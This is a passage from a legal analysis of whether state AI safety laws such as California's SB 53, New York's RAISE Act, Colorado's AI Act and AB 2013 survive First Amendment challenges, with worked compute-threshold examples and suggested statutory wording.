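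A duty to test for weapons uplift is harder to defend. Uplift is the extra ability a model gives someone beyond what other available tools provide. To measure it, a developer must question the model about weapons and have an expert judge the answers. A challenger would say that the law singles out a subject. The state would reply that it wants to learn what the model can do and that the company may release the model whatever the result. The burden on speech is therefore small, and the state has a good chance of passing the last two steps.

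The testing duty becomes a rule about content when the law attaches consequences to particular answers. A statute could do this openly, by listing questions and the answers a model must give, or less obviously, by requiring developers to "mitigate" whatever the test reveals. For a text model, mitigation usually means changing its outputs.

A bar on release after a failed test is the hardest of the three to defend. A Lawfare article considers a rule under which safety experts try to get a model to design a new bioweapon. If they succeed, the developer would have to add controls that work or shelve the model until safety science improves. The article argues that the rule would be constitutional even if no such controls exist yet, because its aim is to prevent a disaster.

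On the third *O'Brien* step, the challenger would answer that the state is blocking the model because of the information it would give users. *Corley* helps the challenger here, because the Second Circuit contrasted DeCSS with a blueprint or a recipe, which does nothing until a person understands it and decides to act. A chatbot's explanation of how to culture anthrax is a recipe in that sense, while a model that can break into a hospital's computers on its own is much more like DeCSS. Precedent therefore better supports a ban on release based on a hacking test than one based on a weapons-advice test, although SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers both dangers.

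The fourth step is also difficult because blocking the release of a general model prevents people from using it for tax returns and chemistry homework as well as for anthrax. In *Corley*, the court upheld a complete ban on posting the program because nobody had proposed a narrower way to stop it from spreading. A state could make the same argument about a model that no known safeguard makes safe, but not about one that a filter would fix. The law should therefore let the developer release the model once it has an adequate fix. It also should not require an official's approval before release, because that would resemble the licensing scheme at issue in the *Bernstein* encryption litigation.

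### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado's AI Act is the main warning for lawmakers who hope a duty on developers will avoid First Amendment trouble. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024. It required developers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination" in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. Like the process duties above, it did not list forbidden outputs.

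xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued on April 9, 2026. In xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company argued that the duty would force it to rebuild Grok around the state's opinions. Its argument had several steps:

- Choosing training data and tuning a model are expressive decisions, like designing a video game.
- Every way of reducing bias changes those decisions. For example, a developer might add "she worked as an engineer" to training data that contains "he worked as an engineer".
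- The duty applies to content about jobs or loans but not to content about protein folding, so it depends on subject matter.
- The attorney general would have to examine Grok's outputs to decide whether xAI had complied.
- The law exempts uses of AI that "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", so it favors one side of a political argument.

xAI also argued that the law would fail even intermediate scrutiny, because it was far too broad. A judge who used AI to make a spreadsheet of clerkship applicants' names and grades could bring the system under the act, with no risk of biased advice. And existing civil rights statutes already prohibit intentional discrimination.

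These are one side's allegations, and Colorado had answers. The act's definition covered only "unlawful" differential treatment or impact, so the state could argue that it was applying ordinary civil rights law to a new tool, and that deciding who gets a loan is conduct. The exemption for diversity efforts was the weakest part of the act, because it let xAI argue that the act discriminated by viewpoint. A rule against all unlawful discrimination would not have given xAI that argument.

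The court has not ruled on any of this. The federal Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, which Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* describes as the Trump administration's first move in court to limit state AI regulation. The department's own complaint relied on the Equal Protection Clause, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). On April 24, Colorado's attorney general joined the plaintiffs in asking for a pause. According to the law firm Proskauer, the court's April 27 order bars enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts final rules to file.

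The legislature then replaced the act before it took effect. On May 14 Polis signed SB 26-189, which applies to automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the new law's main requirements as transparency, documentation and consumer rights. Developers must give their business customers technical documentation on matters such as intended uses and known limitations. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original act, and he and the attorney general had been asking for revisions ever since, so the lawsuit was not the only reason for the change.

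SB 26-189 takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the court's pause covers it too (Chambers and Partners, *Artificial Intelligence 2026*, 2026). At a hearing on October 26, the state was still working on draft rules and expected to finish them only shortly before the law took effect (Crenshaw, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, 2026). The privacy group EPIC thinks the new law may make some or all of xAI's claims moot, leaving the court nothing to decide on them (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*). The law firm McDermott expects xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the replacement as well (McDermott, *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*, 2026).

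Part of xAI's argument would also apply to a catastrophic risk law. Making a model less useful to a weapon-builder also requires a developer to change its training data, tuning or filters. If a court accepts that those are expressive choices, a general duty of "reasonable care" to prevent dangerous outputs will face the same objection. The argument about political viewpoint would be much weaker, because a law against mass casualties need not take a side on a contested social question. A drafter can reduce the remaining risk by naming the steps a developer must take, so a court can judge compliance without asking whether the model gives the right answers.

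### The sample bill as a process duty

The sample bill said that no developer may offer a model that gives users instructions for a mass-casualty weapon. As a process duty, it might read:

> Before and while offering a model, a developer shall take reasonable measures to protect the model's weights from theft, test whether the model can cause mass casualties or materially help a person do so, keep the means to shut it down, and record these steps.

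The changes work as follows:

- "Shall" replaces "no developer may". A company now breaks the law by skipping a step, and the attorney general can prove it from security audits and test records.
- "Before and while offering a model" replaces "offer a model that". Offering the model is no longer the violation. "While" is there because thieves can strike after release and because developers update their models.
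- "Reasonable measures to protect its weights from theft" is new. It contains the word "reasonable", as Colorado's duty did, but here a judge would assess locks and passwords, not the fairness of a model's answers.
- "Test whether it can" replaces "gives". The developer has to find out about an ability and is not liable for a particular answer.
- "Materially help a person" replaces "instructions". A history of the Manhattan Project is no longer a problem, because it gives a weapon-builder little that a library would not. The new words also cover practical help, such as operating laboratory equipment.
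- "Cause mass casualties" replaces "a mass-casualty weapon". The text now names a harm instead of a topic, and it includes an attack on a water system that involves no weapon in the usual sense.
- "Keep the means to shut it down" is new, and it gives officials no power to order a shutdown.
- "Record these steps" is also new. It requires evidence of compliance but does not require the company to publish anything.

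This version has an obvious gap. A developer could test its model, find that it would be a great help to a terrorist, write that down and release it anyway. A legislature willing to accept more legal risk could add a second sentence:

> If a test finds such an ability, the developer shall not offer the model to the public until it has safeguards that further testing shows to be effective.

The words "to the public" let the developer share the model with others, such as a government laboratory that studies defenses. The word "until" makes the ban temporary and lets the company end it without an official's permission. The sentence containing these words still creates most of the bill's First Amendment risk, and it should be separate from the first sentence so that the state can defend each independently.

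### Whether a safety test is still about content

A challenger will say that the redraft just moves the content rule into the test. A tester has to ask a model about anthrax and judge its reply to find out whether it can help someone produce anthrax.

Supreme Court precedent supports this objection. In *Humanitarian Law Project*, the Court refused to treat the ban as a rule about conduct, because those plaintiffs triggered it by communicating a message. In *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992), the Court struck down a parade fee that rose with the expected cost of policing a hostile crowd, holding that listeners' reactions to speech are not a content-neutral reason for regulating that speech. A weapons-uplift test also measures the effect of information on the people who receive it.

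The state replies that the law targets what a model can do and uses the test answers only as evidence of it. Courts often accept words as evidence of something else. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld a longer sentence for an attacker who chose his victim because of race, and allowed courts to use a defendant's statements to prove motive. The state's reply should be enough to defend the first sentence of the redraft, since no penalty depends on any answer the model gives.

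For the release bar, the reply works best when the model acts by itself. A tester can run the model against a copy of a hospital network and see whether it gets in, without interpreting what it wrote along the way. The reply is harder to make when the model advises people. Developers can make that test more functional by giving one group of volunteers the model and another group only ordinary search tools, then comparing how many in each group complete a harmless stand-in for a weapon-making step. The result measures performance, which is better for the state than an official's opinion of a transcript, but the model still helps the volunteers by telling them things.

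A state might also cite an earlier Second Circuit case about Recurrence, a program that told users when to buy and sell currency futures. The court recounted in *Corley* that it had denied First Amendment protection to those signals, even though they were in words, because the sellers told customers to follow them "with no second-guessing". The comparison is imperfect, since people often question chatbots and ignore their advice.

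If the functional argument fails, the state can argue instead that the speech itself is dangerous. Lawfare argues that this kind of help with weapons would probably fall within categories of speech that the Supreme Court already lets governments restrict, such as speech integral to crime. The Second Circuit cited a 1972 decision, *United States v. Featherston*, as holding that the First Amendment does not protect instructions for building an explosive device. But the criminal statute in *Featherston* covered only people who knew, had reason to know or intended that others would use the lesson in a civil disorder. A developer that fails a safety test may have no such knowledge about any particular user.

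Minnesota's ban on AI nudification may let an appeals court consider the capability argument. The law targets technology that can generate a certain kind of image, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI appealed the day it was denied a preliminary injunction, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. But the appeals court could decide the case on xAI's delay in suing, without reaching the capability argument.

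## Using computing power and company size to decide who is covered

The redrafted sample bill imposes duties on "a developer" but never defines the term, so a graduate student who trains a small model at home would have to guard its weights and test whether it can cause mass casualties. To a court, that would look like a burden on far more people than the danger requires. California and New York narrowed their laws by using company revenue and a compute threshold, which is the number of training operations above which the law applies.

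Using computing power and company size to decide who is covered helps the law look content-neutral, because neither measure depends on a model's message. Training a model to praise the governor takes as much computing power as training one to mock him, and an official can check the amount against the developer's records without reading any output. A company also can't escape the law by changing its model's output.

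However, a content-based duty remains content-based even if a neutral criterion determines who is covered. The original sample bill, for example, would still have been content-based if it had applied only above a compute threshold.

### The triggers in California and New York

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) operations. Under the act's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past that threshold. Most of the duties apply only to frontier developers that also exceed the $500 million revenue threshold.

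The count of computing power includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer makes. The definition does not mention distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

As signed in December 2025, New York's RAISE Act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing to train. It also covered models distilled from those if their computing cost more than $5 million, according to a client alert on JD Supra. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the March 2026 amendment removed both the cost test and the distillation rule. The amendment also replaced a company size test based on computing costs with California's revenue test. The definitions in the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general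 business law* (2026), match California's almost word for word.

The fine-tuning rule is hard to apply when one company modifies another's model. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) gives the example of Airbnb, which extensively uses Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen. If Qwen's original training counts, Airbnb might become a frontier developer by tuning the model for customer service. Airbnb couldn't easily check, because Alibaba has not disclosed how much computing it used. If the original training does not count, companies could build near-frontier products on open models and stay outside the law. Airbnb could point out that the act refers to computing that "the person has used, or intends to use", and that Alibaba trained Qwen.

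Doubt about who is covered creates a First Amendment risk. Courts are stricter about vague laws when speech is at stake, because people who can't tell whether a law applies to them may stay quiet to be safe.

### Working out whether a model crosses the line

The usual estimate is:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments it trains on. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how the parameters should change takes about four more. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those active parameters count.

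Training a model with 500 billion active parameters (5 × 10^11) on 30 trillion tokens (3 × 10^13) takes 6 × 5 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold. Training it on 40 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26, so the law covers it.

| Model | Operations | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| 500 billion parameters, 30 trillion tokens | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| The same model with 10% more computing for later training | 9.9 × 10^25 | No |
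| The same model with 12% more computing for later training | 1.008 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 500 billion parameters, 40 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 50 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens, distilled from the 40-trillion-token model | 4.5 × 10^24 | No |

The distilled model falls below a twentieth of the threshold because the count excludes the computing power used to train its teacher model. A company that trained both would still be a frontier developer because of the teacher. But if the distilled model is not itself a frontier model, the company would not have to publish a transparency report on it.

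### The objection that the law singles out a few speakers

In October 2025, outside analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A challenger who persuades a court that developers are speakers would compare SB 53 to Minnesota's ink tax, which fell mostly on a few large newspapers.

The state's best answer is *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994), known as *Turner I*. Congress had required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations, with larger systems setting aside up to a third of their channels. The cable companies argued that the law favored broadcasters over other speakers and should face strict scrutiny.

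The Supreme Court disagreed. It said that favoring some speakers over others calls for strict scrutiny when it reflects a preference about content, but that Congress was responding to cable companies' control of the wire into a subscriber's home. That control lets a cable company cut off a rival's programs, which a newspaper cannot do to another newspaper. The Court also noted that the number of channels a company had to give up depended on its capacity, so the company could not reduce the burden by changing its programs. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, sent the case back for more evidence, and upheld the law 5–4 in 1997.

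A compute threshold fits much of this reasoning. The state would argue that it chose the largest models because of what they can do, just as Congress chose cable companies because they control the wire into subscribers' homes. But the cable rules applied to almost every system in the country, and the Court gave that as one reason for treating them differently from the ink tax. SB 53 covers far fewer companies, though the number may grow. Another alert on JD Supra cites a projection that around 30 models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

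The Court's 2025 TikTok decision also helps the state, because the Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a law that named a single company's app. The Court relied on TikTok's scale as well as foreign control of the app, and stressed that its ruling was narrow.

Texas's 2021 social media law shows how a size threshold can go wrong. It applied to platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States. The trial judge thought the figure was suspicious, partly because legislators had rejected a lower one that would have covered Parler and Gab, two sites popular with conservatives. The Fifth Circuit reversed, relying on *Turner I* and the market power of the largest platforms. The Supreme Court later threw out the Fifth Circuit's judgment for other reasons, so states cannot safely rely on that ruling.

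### Tying the threshold to risk

The statute should state the reason for its threshold, and that reason should be about danger. SB 53's findings refer to serious risks from "the very most advanced" systems and to sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. They also state that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may then require more legislation. A challenger could quote that as an admission that the law leaves out dangerous models. The state could reply that it started with the most urgent part of the problem. New York's amending bill copies many of California's findings but omits both of these, so it offers less explanation of why the law covers only some developers.

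Some legislative findings can make a law harder to defend. In *Turner I*, four justices dissented on whether the cable law was content-neutral, because Congress had praised local and educational programs in its findings. A legislature that complains about chatbots' politics while setting a compute threshold would give a challenger similar evidence.

Revenue is harder to tie to risk than computing power, because a company's sales show whether it can afford compliance but not whether its model is dangerous. California also raised its revenue figure for political reasons. The change from $100 million to $500 million was one of several meant to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025). Courts applying intermediate scrutiny expect a reason for the number a legislature chooses, though not proof that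 it is the only right one.

A revenue test can also miss a dangerous company. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the federal FRONTIER Act, notes that under revenue-only thresholds a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train frontier models and have no duties under the law. The July 2026 version of that House bill has no revenue floor for its basic duties, and its higher tiers depend on spending on AI development as well as revenue. A "large" developer needs more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in such spending, and a "very large" one needs $5 billion and $10 billion, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Spending on AI development is a better sign of what a company might build than total sales, so a test that includes it is easier to defend under *Turner I*. But the commentary estimates that the top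 tier would contain only about five companies, so the singling-out objection would be strongest there.

Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and relies on spending alone. It covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

Exemptions need the same care. New York's amending bill excludes accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. The state can argue that research models rarely reach the public. But someone could still steal one, and in *Sorrell* the Supreme Court counted it against Vermont's law that the state let researchers use records it kept from marketers.

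### Capability triggers

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* recounts that Governor Newsom asked in 2024 whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. A capability trigger bases regulation on the risks. The version of SB 1047 that Lawfare defended had both a compute threshold and a capability trigger, which covered models as capable as those trained with very large amounts of computing. A trigger like that could cover the distilled model in the table if the model were capable enough.

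If a law covers models based on what they can produce, someone must judge what a model can produce before anyone knows whether the law applies. If the trigger is the ability to explain how to make a nerve agent, the law refers to a subject in its first definition. The trigger is also circular, because a developer would have to run the dangerous test to find out whether it had a duty to run it. General tests of mathematics or programming would be easier to defend because they measure skill and have no connection to a disfavored topic, but the state would have to keep replacing them as models learned to pass them.

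Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is the best available way to identify models that deserve further scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk and a developer can know it before training begins. Under this approach, developers whose models exceed the compute threshold have to test them, and the tests then show whether the models are dangerous. This suits a drafter because a company's basic duties never depend on an official's opinion of its model's answers.

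### How thresholds go out of date

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a threshold based on training computing power works only if advanced models need large, monitored computing clusters and models below the threshold are not dangerous. The second condition is getting harder to meet because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this trend as the most widely discussed threat to this kind of regulation.

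Some kinds of training also add far more ability per operation than others. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written in 2025 with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which had extra training in reasoning and ran longer before answering. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1-high scored 77%. Epoch's best guess is that the reasoning training took less than 10% of the computing used for GPT-4o's initial training. Adding that share of computing to the first model in the table above would leave it below the threshold.

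Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and capability. Epoch cites an early example, DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it was trained to imitate and used 3% of that model's training compute. Developers now distill models routinely because small models are cheaper to run. Curl suggests counting the larger model's compute, but acknowledges that officials would have trouble tracing it.

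A developer can also use computing power when people run the model, by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Ansari (2026) estimates in *Beyond Training* that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that makes repeated attempts. None of the European, American and British threshold schemes that Ansari surveyed counts computing power used at this stage. Ansari still considers thresholds a useful first screen.

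An outdated threshold is a legal problem as well as a safety problem. If ordinary models cross 10^26 while more dangerous ones stay below it, a challenger can argue that the threshold is no longer related to catastrophic risk, and the state would lose the reason that makes *Turner I* apply. Lowering the threshold would cover more companies, which would make it harder to argue that the law singles anyone out, but the state would have to justify the burden on all of them. A federal bill drafted by Anthropic would set the threshold at 10^25, which a model with 100 billion active parameters crosses after training on about 17 trillion tokens. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports the investor David Sacks's objection that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

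Updating clauses are the usual response. Starting January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change SB 53's definitions. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. All three would also help defend the law against a vagueness claim. The department cannot change the numbers itself. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but the legislature removed that power. New York's new AI office will report yearly from 2028 and may recommend updates. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) reports that the July version of the act would let a federal agency adjust the threshold by rule. That is faster than amending the statute, but it gives officials a say in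 which companies the law covers.

### A definition for the sample bill

The sample bill could define its key word like this:

> "Developer" means a person who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes operations the person used to modify the model and to train any of the person's other models whose outputs the person used as training data. The legislature sets this threshold because models trained at the largest scale have been the first to show abilities that could help cause mass casualties.

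The words "the person used" exclude Airbnb unless it does that much training itself. "Any other model of its own" covers the distilled model from the table, and the developer will have the records to add up the computing used. A company that distills a competitor's model would not be covered, because it usually cannot find out how much computing the competitor used. The last sentence gives a court a reason for the threshold that is unrelated to message, if the state has evidence for it.

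The definition has no revenue test, so the law covers a wealthy laboratory with no sales, and the state has one fewer number to defend in court. The drawback is that a university or nonprofit that trains a model above the threshold would have the same duties as the largest companies.

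## Requiring developers to disclose facts rather than judgments

The sample bill requires a developer to record its security measures and tests, but not to show the records to anyone outside the company. Lawmakers usually want more than that, and they have most often chosen to require disclosure. SB 53 and the RAISE Act make developers publish safety documents, and another California law, AB 2013, makes them describe their training data. A bipartisan group in the US House has proposed the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, under which the Federal Trade Commission would set similar requirements for training data, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold.

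A disclosure law leaves a company free to build and release any model it likes, and it gives the public more information. That appeals to some free-speech advocates as well as to safety advocates. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, argues in a brief summarized in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that large developers control what outsiders can learn about their systems, and that disclosure laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. It wants courts to apply a relaxed test to laws that spread accurate information about products.

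### Why disclosure counts as compelled speech

The rule against compelled speech covers facts as well as political slogans. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down North Carolina's requirement that professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached the charities. The Court reasoned that forcing someone to deliver a particular message changes the content of what they say. Courts therefore treat a mandatory disclosure as content-based and start from strict scrutiny.

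To get an easier test, a state must first show that the disclosure is commercial speech, in which case courts apply the *Central Hudson* test. If the state also shows that the disclosure is purely factual and uncontroversial, courts may apply *Zauderer* review instead.

The first step can be difficult because courts usually define commercial speech as speech that does no more than propose a sale, and a safety report does not propose one. In doubtful cases, judges ask whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product and whether the speaker has an economic motive, but speech can qualify without all three features. The Ninth Circuit has also treated some disclosures that inform people about a possible purchase as commercial speech. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), it held that drug-price disclosures required by Oregon were commercial speech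 because they contained "product-specific economic information" about drugs on the market.

On the second step, judges disagree about how far *Zauderer* extends. Some apply it to any factual, uncontroversial disclosure about a company's products. A minority would limit it to disclosures that correct misleading advertisements, as in the original case. The Supreme Court recently declined to settle the question in a case about graphic cigarette warnings, according to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026).

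### What earlier rulings say about controversy and opinion

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court considered a California law that required licensed crisis pregnancy centers, which generally oppose abortion, to post a notice about the state's free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice was not about the centers' own services and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". But the Court said it was not questioning "health and safety warnings long considered permissible".

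A year later, in *CTIA v. Berkeley*, the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's requirement that shops warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines. Experts disagreed about the danger, but the shops did not have to "take sides in a heated political controversy". Later panels have been stricter. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have struck down cancer warnings about the food chemical acrylamide and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disputed the risk.

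Two Ninth Circuit rulings from 2024 created a bigger problem for states, because the court decided that the required reports were not commercial speech. One of them, *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024), blocked California's requirement that social media companies report how they handle hate speech, misinformation and similar content. The court wrote that the reports forced companies to reveal their opinions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". It applied strict scrutiny, and California did not argue that its law could pass.

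The other ruling concerned California's design code for children, which required online services to report the risks their products posed to children and their plans to reduce those risks. The court blocked this requirement under strict scrutiny too, because it made businesses "opine on and mitigate" the risk that children would see harmful content. A disclosure is therefore not commercial speech just because it is about a company's own products.

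### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

AB 2013 is the first AI disclosure law to get a serious test in court. Since January 1, 2026, it has required developers that offer generative AI to Californians, even for free, to post "a high-level summary" of their training data. It covers releases since January 2022 and has no size threshold. It exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and defense systems available only to federal bodies. The summary must cover twelve topics:

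1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets further the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, which the developer may give as a range
4. the types of data points
5. whether copyright, trademark or patent law protects any of the data, or all of it is in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
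8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose
10. when the data was collected, and whether collection is still going on
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data generated artificially.

Most of these are plain facts about what a developer did. Topics 2 and 9 come closer to judgment because they require the developer to explain its purposes. Topic 5 can require a legal conclusion about a very large number of documents.

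The law has no penalty of its own, and the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries and did not sue. OpenAI's summary is very general. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI groups the data into broad sources, such as public material and information from users, and says that collection began around 2018. xAI also posted a summary, but it sued, arguing that the law compelled speech, was too vague, and took its trade secrets without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires.

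On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the Central District of California denied a preliminary injunction against the state's AI training disclosure law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces much of his order. Bernal found that the training data summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI models. He gave the example of a consumer who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data to judge whether it is reliable enough. He accepted that some consumers might use the summaries to avoid models they consider politically biased, but said they were entitled to do so.

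Bernal wrote that he "might be inclined" to consider the disclosures factual and uncontroversial, which would satisfy *Zauderer*. But he applied the *Central Hudson* test instead, because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising and xAI's case was even further from that setting. The choice matters because *Central Hudson* lets a judge ask whether the state demanded more disclosure than it needed.

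Bernal did not give a final answer to that question. He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he said that later evidence might show that they help little with important decisions, or that California could have achieved its aim with a narrower law. He therefore warned that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, even though it had not shown the likelihood of success required for an injunction. He also rejected the vagueness claim at this stage. He conceded that "high-level summary" was not very clear by itself, but said that the list of topics made up for it.

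xAI appealed. It argues that strict scrutiny should apply, and that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the law requires only factual, high-level descriptions of a product, and that xAI has not identified any trade secret it would have to publish. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information ends, Popular AI reports. The court had not published a decision by November 28. The trial court has paused its proceedings, and developers must still comply with the law.

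Forrest's question points to a drafting mistake. AB 2013 says that the summary must include, but not be limited to, the twelve topics, so the list is not complete. Bernal accepted that wording on the question of vagueness, but a judge worried about limits on the state's power may find it harder to accept. California would have lost little by making the list complete.

### What the climate ruling adds

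Nine days before the xAI argument, the Ninth Circuit decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to two California climate laws from 2023. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to report every two years on their climate-related financial risks. The US Chamber of Commerce sued, joined by a national farmers' organization and California business groups (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*). The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675 (The Dispute Index, 2026, *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit*).

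At a January hearing, the judges asked how to separate standardized factual data from a narrative that depends on a company's judgment, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* (2026). On November 9, a divided panel applied that distinction to SB 253, separating the law into two parts.

The emissions law sorts emissions into three categories. For a large bakery company, Scope 1 would include emissions from the gas its ovens burn, Scope 2 would cover emissions from generating its electricity, and Scope 3 would include emissions from the farms that grow its wheat.

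The court held that Scope 1 and Scope 2 reports are commercial speech because they contain facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors. It compared them to product warnings. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the court's observation that no company had to "attribute culpability" or "assign moral significance to its emissions". The judges did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied, because the reporting requirement probably passes intermediate scrutiny. They also rejected the argument that California should have made its own estimates.

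The Scope 3 reporting requirement failed because it concerns what other people do. The court held that "diffuse third-party conduct" is too remote from the reporting company's own operations to count as commercial speech, and it applied strict scrutiny. A company would have to collect figures from suppliers and contractors or rely on industry averages. The court doubted that either method was accurate enough to justify the requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). It said the state had less burdensome options, such as voluntary reporting or its own estimates.

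The climate-risk reports in SB 261 failed strict scrutiny for a different reason. A company would have to predict how future legislation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation might affect it, and say how climate change should influence its business plans. The court called the results "subjective ideological assessments". Morrison Foerster reports that the court faulted the state for not using less restrictive means, such as encouraging voluntary disclosure or regulating emissions directly.

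The ruling is preliminary and decides only which claims are likely to succeed. The trial court must still decide whether SB 253 can operate without Scope 3. *Sanchez* binds other Ninth Circuit panels, including the one deciding xAI's appeal, unless a larger panel or the Supreme Court disagrees.

On balance, it should help California there. The data a developer used to train its model is a historical fact about its own operations, like the gas a bakery burned. xAI could respond that its data came from other people, as Scope 3 emissions do. But a developer already has the files it trained on, whereas a bakery has to ask the farm about its tractors. xAI has a better argument about investors, because the court tied direct emissions to investment decisions, while California, like Bernal, relies on consumers who are choosing a model.

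### SB 53's disclosures, from fact to judgment

Most of the rulings so far suggest that disclosure requirements become harder to defend as they move from what a company did to what it thinks. SB 53 requires disclosures across this range, and the table starts with the most factual.

| SB 53 disclosure | Who receives it | Fact or judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, supported languages, restrictions on use | The public | Fact |
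| How far third parties took part in risk assessments | The public | Fact |
| Report of a safety incident | A state office | Mostly fact, but the company sometimes has to judge how much an event raised the risk |
| Safety framework | The public | The company's own policy, on topics chosen by the state |
| Results of risk assessments | The public, in summary | Fact if the company gives test scores, judgment if it gives a level of risk |
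| Justification for changing the framework | The public | Judgment |
| Assessment of catastrophic risk from a new model | The public, in summary | Judgment, including prediction |
| Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | A state office | Judgment, including prediction |

The disclosures at the top should survive a First Amendment challenge if *Sanchez* stands. A release date, for example, is a fact that tells customers something about a product on sale.

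The requirement to justify changes to the framework is vulnerable to challenge. In *X Corp.*, the court said that a company's existing policies may be commercial speech, but that its "opinions about and reasons for those policies" are different. California could answer that reasons for changing a laboratory's security plan are less political than reasons for deleting posts about an election. It could also cite a Fifth Circuit decision, mentioned by Sokhansanj and Arnold, that applied *Zauderer* to a federal rule requiring companies to explain why they buy back their own shares. That decision does not bind judges in California.

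The catastrophic risk assessments seem most similar to what failed in *Sanchez*. Like a climate-risk report, they require a company to predict something that may never happen. Some of the danger also comes from people outside the company who might misuse the model, much as Scope 3 emissions come from a company's suppliers and customers. California still has a good argument that the assessments are different.

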